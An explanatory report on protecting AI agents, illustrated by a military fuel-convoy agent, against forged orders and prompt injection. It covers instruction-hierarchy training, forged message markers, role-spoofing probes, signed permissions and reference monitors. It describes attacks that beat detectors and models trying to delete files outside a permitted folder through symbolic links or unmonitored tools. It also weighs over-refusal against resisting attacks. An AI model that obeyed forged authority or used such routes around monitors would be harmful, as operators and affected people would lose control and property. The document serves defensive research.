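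In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for the company, and to scrutinize requests that unlock a behavior more closely than requests to be more careful. If somebody claiming to be the developer asks a chatbot to stop swearing, the chatbot can comply without verifying the claim, because it would do the same for any user.

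A little decision theory shows when this asymmetry makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *L* the loss from obeying a false claim, and *R* the loss from ignoring a genuine one. Obeying has the lower expected loss when

*p* < *R*/(*R* + *L*)

Suppose *R* is 1 in both of these cases. If a chatbot stops swearing because an impostor told it to, the harm is tiny, say 0.01, so the chatbot should comply unless it is at least 99% sure that the claim is false. If an agent sends fuel trucks down an unapproved road for an impostor, the harm might be 50, so the agent should refuse if the chance of a forgery is above about 2%.

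The rule is less safe in war, because the enemy may want its target to be cautious. In Operation Corona, false controllers reported fog so that German pilots would land, which took fighters out of the battle. Obeying a forged order to halt the convoy until further notice would also seem cautious, but the battalion might run out of fuel. A military agent would have to judge each request by the loss it could cause, because stopping sometimes causes the greatest loss.

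### Training on conflicting instructions

Published rules affect a model only as far as training makes it follow them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's most detailed recent account of that training. It presents a set of exercises for teaching the instruction hierarchy by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

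They define the correct behavior with sets. Start with *B*₀, all possible replies, and go through the roles from the highest rank down. If *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that role *i* would accept, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if any reply is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Each role may narrow the set of replies that the roles above it allow, but an instruction that would leave no acceptable reply has no effect. This definition takes the roles as given and doesn't cover who is behind them.

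Each training exercise has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks whether the reply obeyed the high-ranking instruction. A second model with no safety training fills the slot. It writes an attack, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it until it runs out of attempts, so the attacks get harder to resist as the model improves. The tasks are easy, so a failure nearly always means the model followed the wrong instruction, not that it lacked the ability to do the task.

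*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gets exact answers differently, by running a program for each of two conflicting text-processing instructions. This produces one reply that obeys the higher-priority instruction and one that obeys the lower. Training teaches the model to prefer the first reply.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on their exercises. Its average score for keeping to the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, many of them unlike the exercises. It also got much better at resisting fake system messages that handed authority to the attacker, a kind of attack the researchers had left out of training. Its resistance to a fixed set of OpenAI's own prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. Its score on conflicts between the system message and the developer message stayed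 at 86%.

People who could adapt their attacks had more success than the fixed tests did. The researchers hired 127 workers and offered a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task the workers broke.

| Target | Assignments in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per assignment | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
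| After training, with a monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The monitor was a second copy of the trained model, used to check whether a finished reply obeyed the ranking. Two copies tend to make the same mistake when they answer the same question, so the monitor may have helped because its task was different.

Training made the model harder to deceive, but not safe against a persistent attacker. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout the run, although the monitor slowed the increase.

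### Marking every token with its role

Other researchers have changed the model's design. In an ordinary model, only the markers between messages show who is speaking, so a token in a long tool result may be thousands of positions from the nearest marker. Edelman and colleagues review several proposals for making the speaker's role clearer to the model.

The simplest one, from Wu and colleagues and separately from Panickssery and Ackerman, gives each role a vector of its own and adds it to every token. The model's input for a token then becomes

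input vector = vector for the word + vector for the role

If an intruder types a fake user message into a supply request, the surrounding software still adds the vector for "tool" to every word, and the intruder cannot change that by typing. Wang and colleagues instead leave gaps in the position numbers that mark each token's place. For example, one message might end at position 400 and the next begin at 500, which distinguishes the real boundary from a typed imitation. Su and colleagues go further and feed each role into the model as a separate stream.

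All these researchers report better resistance to prompt injection, but according to Edelman and colleagues, none of them tested it against forged message markers, which are among the most effective attacks. The designs also supply the correct role without forcing the model to use it, so a model could still learn to infer the role from the text's style. Even a model that always used the role vector could identify only the channel a message came through, not who wrote it.

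### Training against one forgery and missing another

Edelman and colleagues tested how a model's way of identifying speakers changes during training. They trained tiny networks on artificial conversations in which users and tools drew their words from different distributions, so a speaker could be identified by vocabulary. The three training stages imitated how developers make a real model.

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens, like the transcripts found on web pages.
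2. In instruction tuning, every message had genuine special markers.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained a message written in another role's vocabulary, and the network had to respond according to the true role.

After the second stage, the networks ignored forged markers but accepted anything written in a user's vocabulary. The third stage fixed that weakness by making them rely on markers instead. But training had never required them to distinguish real markers from imitations, so forged markers now worked. An attack that combined a user's vocabulary with forged markers worked both before and after the third stage.

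The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, one on tool results with misleading content and the other on tool results with forged markers. They asked each version whether certain words in a conversation came from a tool. The table shows how often each version answered correctly on forgeries it had not seen in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
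|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version became perfect at the task it was trained on and improved little or not at all on others. This could explain why recent commercial models reject crude injections yet obey forged user messages, although their developers don't publish enough about training to confirm it. The test also measured only the model's answers about a quotation, not its actions.

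Edelman and colleagues accept that training on both kinds of forgery may defeat the attacks they studied, but they expect somebody to find a third kind. Their results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, since the OpenAI exercises did improve resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Much of the difference is probably due to the variety of the training. Guo and colleagues let an attacking model search for whatever still worked, while Edelman and colleagues deliberately limited each version to one kind of forgery.

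### A detector that compares belief with fact

The software that assembles a model's input always has a record of every message's true role. Edelman and colleagues use this to catch forgeries without retraining the model. They read the model's activations to see which role it seems to assign to each token, and raise an alarm if it seems to assign any part of a tool result a role other than tool.

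The researchers first tried to detect forgeries by asking the model who had sent a passage. This caught every forgery in the test until they added a sentence to the injected text telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. Detection then fell to 0% on Google's Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

Their second method trains a probe, similar to the role probes of Ye and colleagues, on 86,650 fake conversations with correct markers, in which every message is a string of random tokens. Since random tokens have no style or meaning, the probe could learn only how the model represents the role itself. It performed better than probes trained on actual injections, and the added sentence did not affect it.

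On both models, the probe caught more than 99% of the forgeries with no false alarms. But the threshold that achieves this depends on the test data, because it sits just above the highest score among the test's 2,156 harmless runs and conversations. If new traffic were similar, the chance that the next one scored above all of them would be 1 in 2,157, or about five false alarms in the earlier example of 9,900 genuine orders. Military messages might produce more, since they look nothing like the office tasks and tool calls in the test.

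The probe needs access to the model's activations, so a brigade could use it only by running the model itself or having the supplier install the probe. Edelman and colleagues report that Anthropic already uses similar probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. An enemy with a copy of the same open-weight model could practice evading the probe.

The probe is designed to detect only role spoofing. If the remarks field says that division operations has ordered a new route, and the agent correctly recognizes this as text from a tool, there is no role error for the probe to detect, even if the claim is false.

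### How resistance leads to refusals

A model can become harder to deceive by refusing more often, and training that includes only attacks rewards this. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden. In one exercise, the high-ranking message contains a password marked as not confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal the password fails. They also trained a version without these exercises. The table converts the researchers' scores into failure rates, using two tests for the harmless requests.

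| Version of GPT-5-Mini | Broke the higher-ranking instruction | Failed on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained on all the exercises | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Trained without the harmless exercises | 4.3% | 16.9% |

Leaving out the harmless exercises lowered the violation rate by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the failure rate on legitimate requests by 11.9 points. In a separate set of safety tests, the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

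The middle row shows that good training can reduce both kinds of error at once. Some of the improvement is narrow, because one of the two tests closely resembled the training exercises. On the other test, which used requests from the password game Tensor Trust, the failure rate rose from 9% to 10%. The fully trained model also did slightly worse in ordinary chat, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model instead of 71%.

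In all of these harmless requests, however, the model could find the right answer in its input, because the higher-ranking message did not forbid what the lower-ranking one asked. A genuine order from division in the remarks field has only its own text as evidence, and a forger can write the same text.

The statistical limit on telling forgeries from genuine orders puts a number on the problem. Let *a* be the share of forged orders that the agent accepts and *b* the share of genuine orders that it refuses. The agent accepts a genuine order with probability 1 − *b* and a forged one with probability *a*. The gap between these probabilities, (1 − *b*) − *a*, cannot exceed *d*, the total variation distance between the two sources. Rearranging gives

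*a* + *b* ≥ 1 − *d*

Training can bring a poor model down to this limit by teaching it to use all the evidence in the text, but no lower, because *d* depends on what officers and forgers write. The table shows what happens if the brigade allows no more than 1% of forgeries through.

| What the agent has to go on | *d* | Genuine orders it must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Forgers write exactly as officers do | 0 | At least 99% |
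| The question about which bridge closed yesterday | 0.35 | At least 64% |
| A secret two-letter authenticator, used once | 0.9985 | None |

In the last row, a forger has to guess the letters and succeeds once in 676 attempts, while an officer who has the letters and reads them correctly always succeeds.

Given this limit, training could solve the problem only where genuine and forged messages can be reliably told apart. Genuine message markers differ from typed imitations, so *d* is 1 for a forged user message in a tool result, and a model that learned the correct rule would make neither kind of error. When a false claim is typed into the same field as true ones, *d* may be close to zero, and even a better model could then reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

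### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem, and a measure that helps with one half often harms the other. For example, an extra lock makes unauthorized use harder, but it can also jam when the order is real.

In the formula, both *a* and *b* have to be close to zero, so *d* has to be close to 1. Armed forces achieve this with secret codes, which a forger cannot reproduce, and add separate safeguards for each half of the problem. For Minuteman missiles, the second launch vote helps prevent unauthorized launches ("never"), and the power to override a crew that blocks a launch helps ensure that authorized launches happen ("always"). Neither the codes nor the safeguards rely on the crew's opinion of whether the order sounds right.

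Major Hering's case shows why armed forces hesitate to ask for that opinion. General Dougherty objected that an officer who would turn the key only if the order seemed justified might not turn it when the country needed it. An agent trained to refuse absurd orders has the same kind of discretion. Eventually it will need to carry out a real order that looks absurd, such as abandoning good fuel because the enemy is an hour away. For a fuel convoy, the brigade can have the agent hold such an order and ask about it, so that it delays a real order instead of refusing it. The harm from the delay depends on how quickly somebody answers.

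Tests of false authority seldom report how often a model would refuse genuine orders. When a genuine order has the same text as a forged one and arrives through the same channel, no new experiment is needed, because the model responds to both in the same way. Eight Anthropic models never deleted files in response to Leong's forged notice, so they would not have deleted them if a real administrator had left the same notice in the agent's memory.

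## How would authenticated orders work for an AI agent?

An agent's software could distinguish a real administrator's notice from a forged one if the real notice carried proof that a forger could not copy and a program outside the model checked that proof. Banks and cloud services already protect ordinary software this way. The following hypothetical design puts the same protections around the convoy agent.

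### The signed order

Suppose division operations really does want convoy 4 to leave route 7 and take route 12, a new road not on the agent's approved list. An officer fills in a form with the fields below, and the officer's computer signs it with the private key on the officer's identity card.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Division operations, duty officer | An order from an office without the authority |
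| Recipient | The brigade's convoy agent | Use of the order on another brigade's agent |
| Permitted action | Send convoy 4, up to 30 trucks, by route 12 | Use of the order for anything else |
| Valid | 0300 to 0700 on March 14 | Use of the order after it lapses |
| Serial number | 0417 | A second use within those four hours |
| Signature | A number computed from all the fields above and the private key | Forgery and alteration |

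The signature has to cover every field, including the times and the serial number. If the form has a space for the officer to explain the change in prose, the signature covers that too, but only the model will interpret the explanation.

### From the order to the trucks

The order then goes through six steps, and the model takes part in only the fourth.

1. A checking program receives the order before the model does. It verifies the signature with the officer's public key and compares the recipient, time and serial number with its own records. If any check fails, it discards the order and alerts the transport officer.
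2. The program looks up the issuer in a table of who may order what. Division operations may change a route, for example, but may not tell the brigade to destroy its fuel.
3. The program creates a permission token, a record of what the agent may now do. (It has nothing to do with the tokens that make up a model's input.) This one allows a single movement of convoy 4 by route 12 and lapses at 0700. It stays in the surrounding software, so the model cannot leak it.
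4. The model reads the verified order with the rest of its input, works out a plan and produces a tool call to move the convoy.
5. A reference monitor, which is a program that the model's output cannot change, compares the tool call with the token. It passes the call on if the convoy, route, number of trucks and time all match, and otherwise blocks it.
6. For a few grave actions, such as abandoning fuel, the monitor also waits for a second officer to approve. That officer sees the signed order and the exact tool call instead of the agent's summary.

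The monitor has to check every call, because a permission can lapse or be wrong by the time the agent uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, warns that attackers can exploit outdated approvals if a system checks permissions only at startup. The system's designers also have to make the list of grave actions, which the guidance recommends, according to the news site CyberScoop. If the agent made the list, an injected text could persuade it that no approval was necessary. TechInformed reports that the guidance's examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

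Routine work needs no signature from division. When the transport officer logs in, the software creates a standing token for the approved routes. Battalions sign their supply requests, and their signature authorizes them to ask for fuel but not to choose the route.

The suspicious line in the remarks field therefore arrives inside a properly signed fuel request. The model may treat the line as a genuine order, but when it tries to send the convoy by route 12, the monitor finds no token for that route and blocks the call. The monitor also blocks a genuine order from a division officer who used the wrong form, but the officer, unlike a forger, can sign the order and send it again.

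| What the enemy tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| An unsigned order in an email or remarks field | The reference monitor, because no token allows the action |
| An order signed with the wrong key | The signature check |
| A genuine order with "route 12" changed to "route 6" | The signature check |
| Yesterday's genuine order | The expiry time |
| A second copy of today's order | The serial number |
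| A genuine order copied to another brigade's agent | The recipient field |
| An order to change route signed by a battalion clerk | The table of who may order what |
| Text that persuades the agent to send convoy 5 as well | The reference monitor, because convoy 5 is out of scope |
| An order signed with a stolen card and PIN | Nothing, until somebody reports the theft or a second officer objects |
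| Text that persuades the agent to misuse a valid token | Nothing, if the action is within scope |

An enemy might suppress an order instead of forging one. If division cancels the change of route and an intruder deletes the cancellation, every remaining record is genuine. Leong notes that checking records one at a time cannot reveal a deletion. Consecutive serial numbers would show that order 0418 was missing, but only after 0419 arrived.

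### Leong's sandbox test

Leong built a smaller system of this kind and tested it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real files for the agent to delete. Instead of a digital signature, each record carried an authentication code based on a shared key. Records expired after 300 seconds and worked only once. The software issued tokens that limited deletion to one folder and hid them from the model (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro).

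Leong ran each of the nine scenarios 50 times on each model, for 1,350 trials in all. The table groups the scenarios by what they tested.

| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The software rejected all 750 |
| Authenticated record containing an attacker's request, no token | 150 | 123 attempts to delete, all blocked |
| The same with a valid token, target outside the permitted folder | 108 | 83 attempts to delete outside the folder, all blocked |
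| The same with a valid token, target inside the permitted folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
| Deletion that the owner had approved | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 trials |

No trial removed a file outside the permitted folder, but 750 of the 1,350 trials ended before any model ran, and only 300 involved a token. The hardest test was the 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder. Zero successes in 83 independent attempts would put the true success rate below 3.5% with 95% confidence, but these attempts were not independent because they came from three models reading the same sixteen texts.

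Thirty-four of the 83 attempts used a symbolic link, a shortcut in one folder that leads to another. A simpler monitor that checked only the requested path's name would have allowed all 34, and files outside the permitted folder would have disappeared in 28 of 36 trials. Leong's monitor followed the link before allowing or blocking the request. The convoy's monitor would need a similar precaution, because if an intruder can edit the map database so that "route 12" refers to a different road, a tool call with the right name will send the trucks to the wrong place.

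### Why this was a test of function

A code made with the wrong key always fails Leong's check. Running the forgery scenarios 750 times therefore confirmed that the software was working, but revealed little about a determined attacker, who would look for a way around the check. For this reason, Leong calls the result a test of functional correctness.

The untested attacks include stealing a key, changing a file between the check and the deletion, flooding the system with requests, and writing a record that the checking program and the model interpret differently. The prototype also could not replace or revoke keys. It built the model's input from the original text instead of the stored, verified record, so the test did not show that only authenticated text could reach the model.

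In a separate set of 473 attacks, 440 never reached the monitor, and the other 33 exposed one flaw. The software rejected records that were too old by computing their age, so a record dated ten minutes in the future had a negative age and passed. Leong fixed this by rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead. Only somebody with the key could have exploited the flaw, but it was in the simplest part of the system, and a larger system would have more places for such mistakes.

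The monitor can also check only the tools it covers. Three times, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a code-execution tool that was not on the monitor's list. The sandbox ran nothing, but on a working system such a tool might have deleted files unchecked. In an earlier experiment, the attacker asked for an action that the monitor did not cover, and GPT-4.1-nano carried it out every time. If the convoy agent can email drivers as well as issue movement orders, the monitor has to cover email too.

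The verification step before the model did help in a different experiment, which used prewritten conversations and 37 models. Replacing the unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed reduced the average attack success rate from 45.2% to 2.5%. The remaining successes all came from conversations where the rest of the text still invited the model to act.

### What the checks did not stop

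The agent deleted files in 31 of the 42 trials where an attacker's text asked it to delete files inside the permitted folder. Every check passed, because the agent held a valid token and a trusted program had authenticated the record containing the text. That program hadn't judged the record's content, just as a mail gateway might authenticate every email it stores. Security engineers call a program like this agent a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets it to misuse its own authority.

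The agent deleted files in 74% of these trials and in 80% of those where the owner really had approved the deletion. Some failures to delete occurred because the test cut off Claude Sonnet 5's replies at 500 tokens. With a higher limit, the figures were 36 of 42 (86%) and 144 of 150 (96%). The requests were not identical, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the monitor did not distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones because it had no information that would have let it do so.

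Such misuse is also hard to discover afterward. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and has the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity.

The token does limit the damage. If it allows *n* actions and the worst of them would cause a loss of *L*, then

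total loss ≤ *n* × *L*

provided that the monitor covers every way of acting and the enemy cannot obtain another token. This holds even if the model believes everything the enemy writes. With the token for route 12, the enemy can at worst influence one movement of 30 trucks, while an agent without limits could lose the whole fleet. Training gives no comparable guarantee, since it changes how often a model makes a mistake and not how much harm one mistake can do.

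### A signature covers the words

The checking program can establish that division wrote an order, but the model has to interpret it. Suppose a signed order allows route 12 "if route 7 is blocked". A false report of a collapsed bridge on route 7, typed in the remarks field, may be enough to make the model choose route 12, so the enemy does not need to forge an order.

The brigade could also require a signature on reports. This would exclude a stranger's email, but also a warning from a villager or a passing allied unit. A signature shows only who made the report, so a frightened scout could still sign a mistaken one. The brigade could instead have the monitor require reports from two separate sources, which helps as long as the same false story hasn't reached both.

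Human subordinates also have to interpret orders, and both an officer and a model can ask when unsure what "blocked" means. But a model that has already concluded from a text that the road is blocked has no reason to ask.

Fixed forms reduce the problem by leaving less to interpret. They work well for an order such as "convoy 4, route 12", but badly for commander's intent. Suppose the brigade has 8 convoys, 12 routes and 24 possible departure hours, which makes 8 × 12 × 24 = 2,304 possible movements. Division's signed order allows four of them, one for each hour from 0300. If dawn is six hours away, an order to fuel the battalion before dawn, by any convoy and any route, would allow 8 × 12 × 6 = 576. If the enemy persuades the agent to choose any one of those 576, the monitor will permit it.

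A shorter list is safer, but it leaves out useful options because nobody can foresee every action that would serve the commander's purpose. For example, a farm track might turn out to be the only dry road.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a proposal to the US standards agency, would tie an agent's authority to a stated intent and narrow that authority each time one agent delegates to another. Numerical limits are easy to enforce. If an agent may move 30 trucks, software can stop it from authorizing another agent to move 40. Enforcing the intent is harder, because something has to judge whether taking route 12 serves that intent. A second model could make that judgment, but the enemy could try to deceive that model too.

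### Slow checks and cut links

A commander might object that these checks would make the agent too slow in a fight and useless when the enemy jams its communications. Nichols wants agents that can continue when nobody can reach headquarters, but an agent that needs a fresh signature for each decision would have to stop. Strict checks can also block useful work. When Leong tested rules that sorted requests by their source, full enforcement reduced the attack success rate from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request from a user or tool for a privileged action.

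Checking a signature adds little delay. An ordinary computer can do it in less than a millisecond, while a model usually takes seconds to answer and a second officer may take minutes. The brigade can store the public keys beforehand and check signatures without a network connection, so a signed order that arrives on a memory stick by motorcycle is as easy to verify as one that arrives by satellite.

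The agent does need the link to receive new permissions, approval from a distant officer, and news that a key has been stolen. Headquarters can prepare for losing the first two by delegating limited authority in advance. The agent might hold a token that covers any approved route and up to 30 trucks a night, and need a new signature only to exceed those limits. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, mentions a similar idea, in which a user approves an agent's "flight plan" once instead of approving each step.

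An expiry time limits the harm from a stolen key when its owner cannot report the loss, but it also limits how long an isolated unit can work. Suppose each permission lasts *T* hours and headquarters issues a new one when the old one runs out. A thief who steals a permission at a random moment can use it for *T*/2 hours on average. If the link fails at a random moment and stays down for *D* hours, the agent is without permission for an average of *D* − *T*/2 hours when *T* is at most *D*, and *D*²/(2*T*) hours when *T* is longer. The table shows the result for a 12-hour outage.

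| Lifetime of each permission | Average time a thief can use it | Average time the agent has no permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 11.5 hours |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 72 hours | 36 hours | 1 hour |

No single lifetime is good in both columns, but the brigade can do better by setting different lifetimes for different actions. For example, authority could last three days for approved routes, where a thief could do little harm, and one hour for unlisted roads. Expiry also depends on the agent's clock. An enemy who set it back, perhaps by broadcasting false satellite time signals, would make expired orders valid again.

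When a permission runs out, the agent needs a default action. Stopping can be the worst choice for a fuel convoy, even though it is the obvious one for most software, so the default should depend on the mission. Division might sign an instruction in advance telling the convoy to take route 7 as planned if there is no contact by 0400. An enemy can trigger this instruction by jamming the link, so division has to choose a default it can accept even when the enemy decides the timing.

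These measures help with decisions the commander can predict. Suppose route 7 really is mined, but the officer who knows this can't reach the agent and no permission covers the safe road. The agent will either stop or drive into the mines. A broader permission would let it look for another route, but would also let a forged warning divert it. The commander has to choose between these risks before the link fails.

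### Official work on agent identity

Public standards for this kind of system are still at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and two colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper made up mostly of questions. They asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how organizations should issue and revoke agents' keys, and how to keep permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

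The paper proposes to build on existing standards. OAuth, which lets a person give one program limited access to another, would supply the permission tokens. SPIFFE would give each running agent a cryptographic identity, and Next Generation Access Control would express the rules about who may do what. The project would at first cover only agents inside an organization, not those from untrusted outside sources, so it might not cover an allied army's agent.

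*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on November 10, reports more than 600 responses and still describes NIST's demonstration project as planned. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second article in a series on the subject, appeared two weeks earlier.

*Back to the Future*, the first article in the series, reports that many people give an agent their own password or account, so the records cannot show whether the person or the agent acted. Others give it a permanent key, which works for anybody who finds it in a log or a settings file. NIST recommends that each agent have its own credentials, tied to the person or system operating it, and short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It also points to methods that make a token useless to a thief who lacks a matching secret key.

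Guidance on the tokens themselves is more developed. On September 15, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting them. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. Researchers have also proposed ways to connect tokens to people. In a framework from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, users delegate restricted authority to agents and keep a record of who is accountable.

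Identity standards mainly establish which agent is acting and for whom. An agent with a fully verified identity could still obey the false line in the remarks field and send the attacker's order to the trucks under its own genuine name. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* concludes from its experiments that a conversation with a model must never create or change anyone's authorization, and identity standards need that rule as well.

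US government agencies do not yet have a common way to establish even an AI agent's identity, according to a statement by Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, that PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August. The five-country guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the convoy.

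The Pentagon has strong identity checks for people. The Department of Defense's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks* (2025) makes digital certificates, such as those on identity cards, the main way for users to log in to those networks. Where communications are poor, it waives the requirement that backup login methods connect to a central identity service. The memo expressly excludes "Non-Person Entities", the department's term for devices and software with their own identities. The department issues certificates to servers and other devices under separate rules and could also issue them to an AI agent.

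The department is also replacing the identity system that these checks depend on. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports that the current system has fragmented directories, "severe latency" when users move between the services' networks, and permission rules that cannot respond to changing circumstances. Those rules would be a serious weakness for an agent whose authority is supposed to change with each order. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, asked companies in November to propose a prototype. The agency has until September 2027 to provide a system for networks up to the secret level. Mitchell's account does not mention AI agents.
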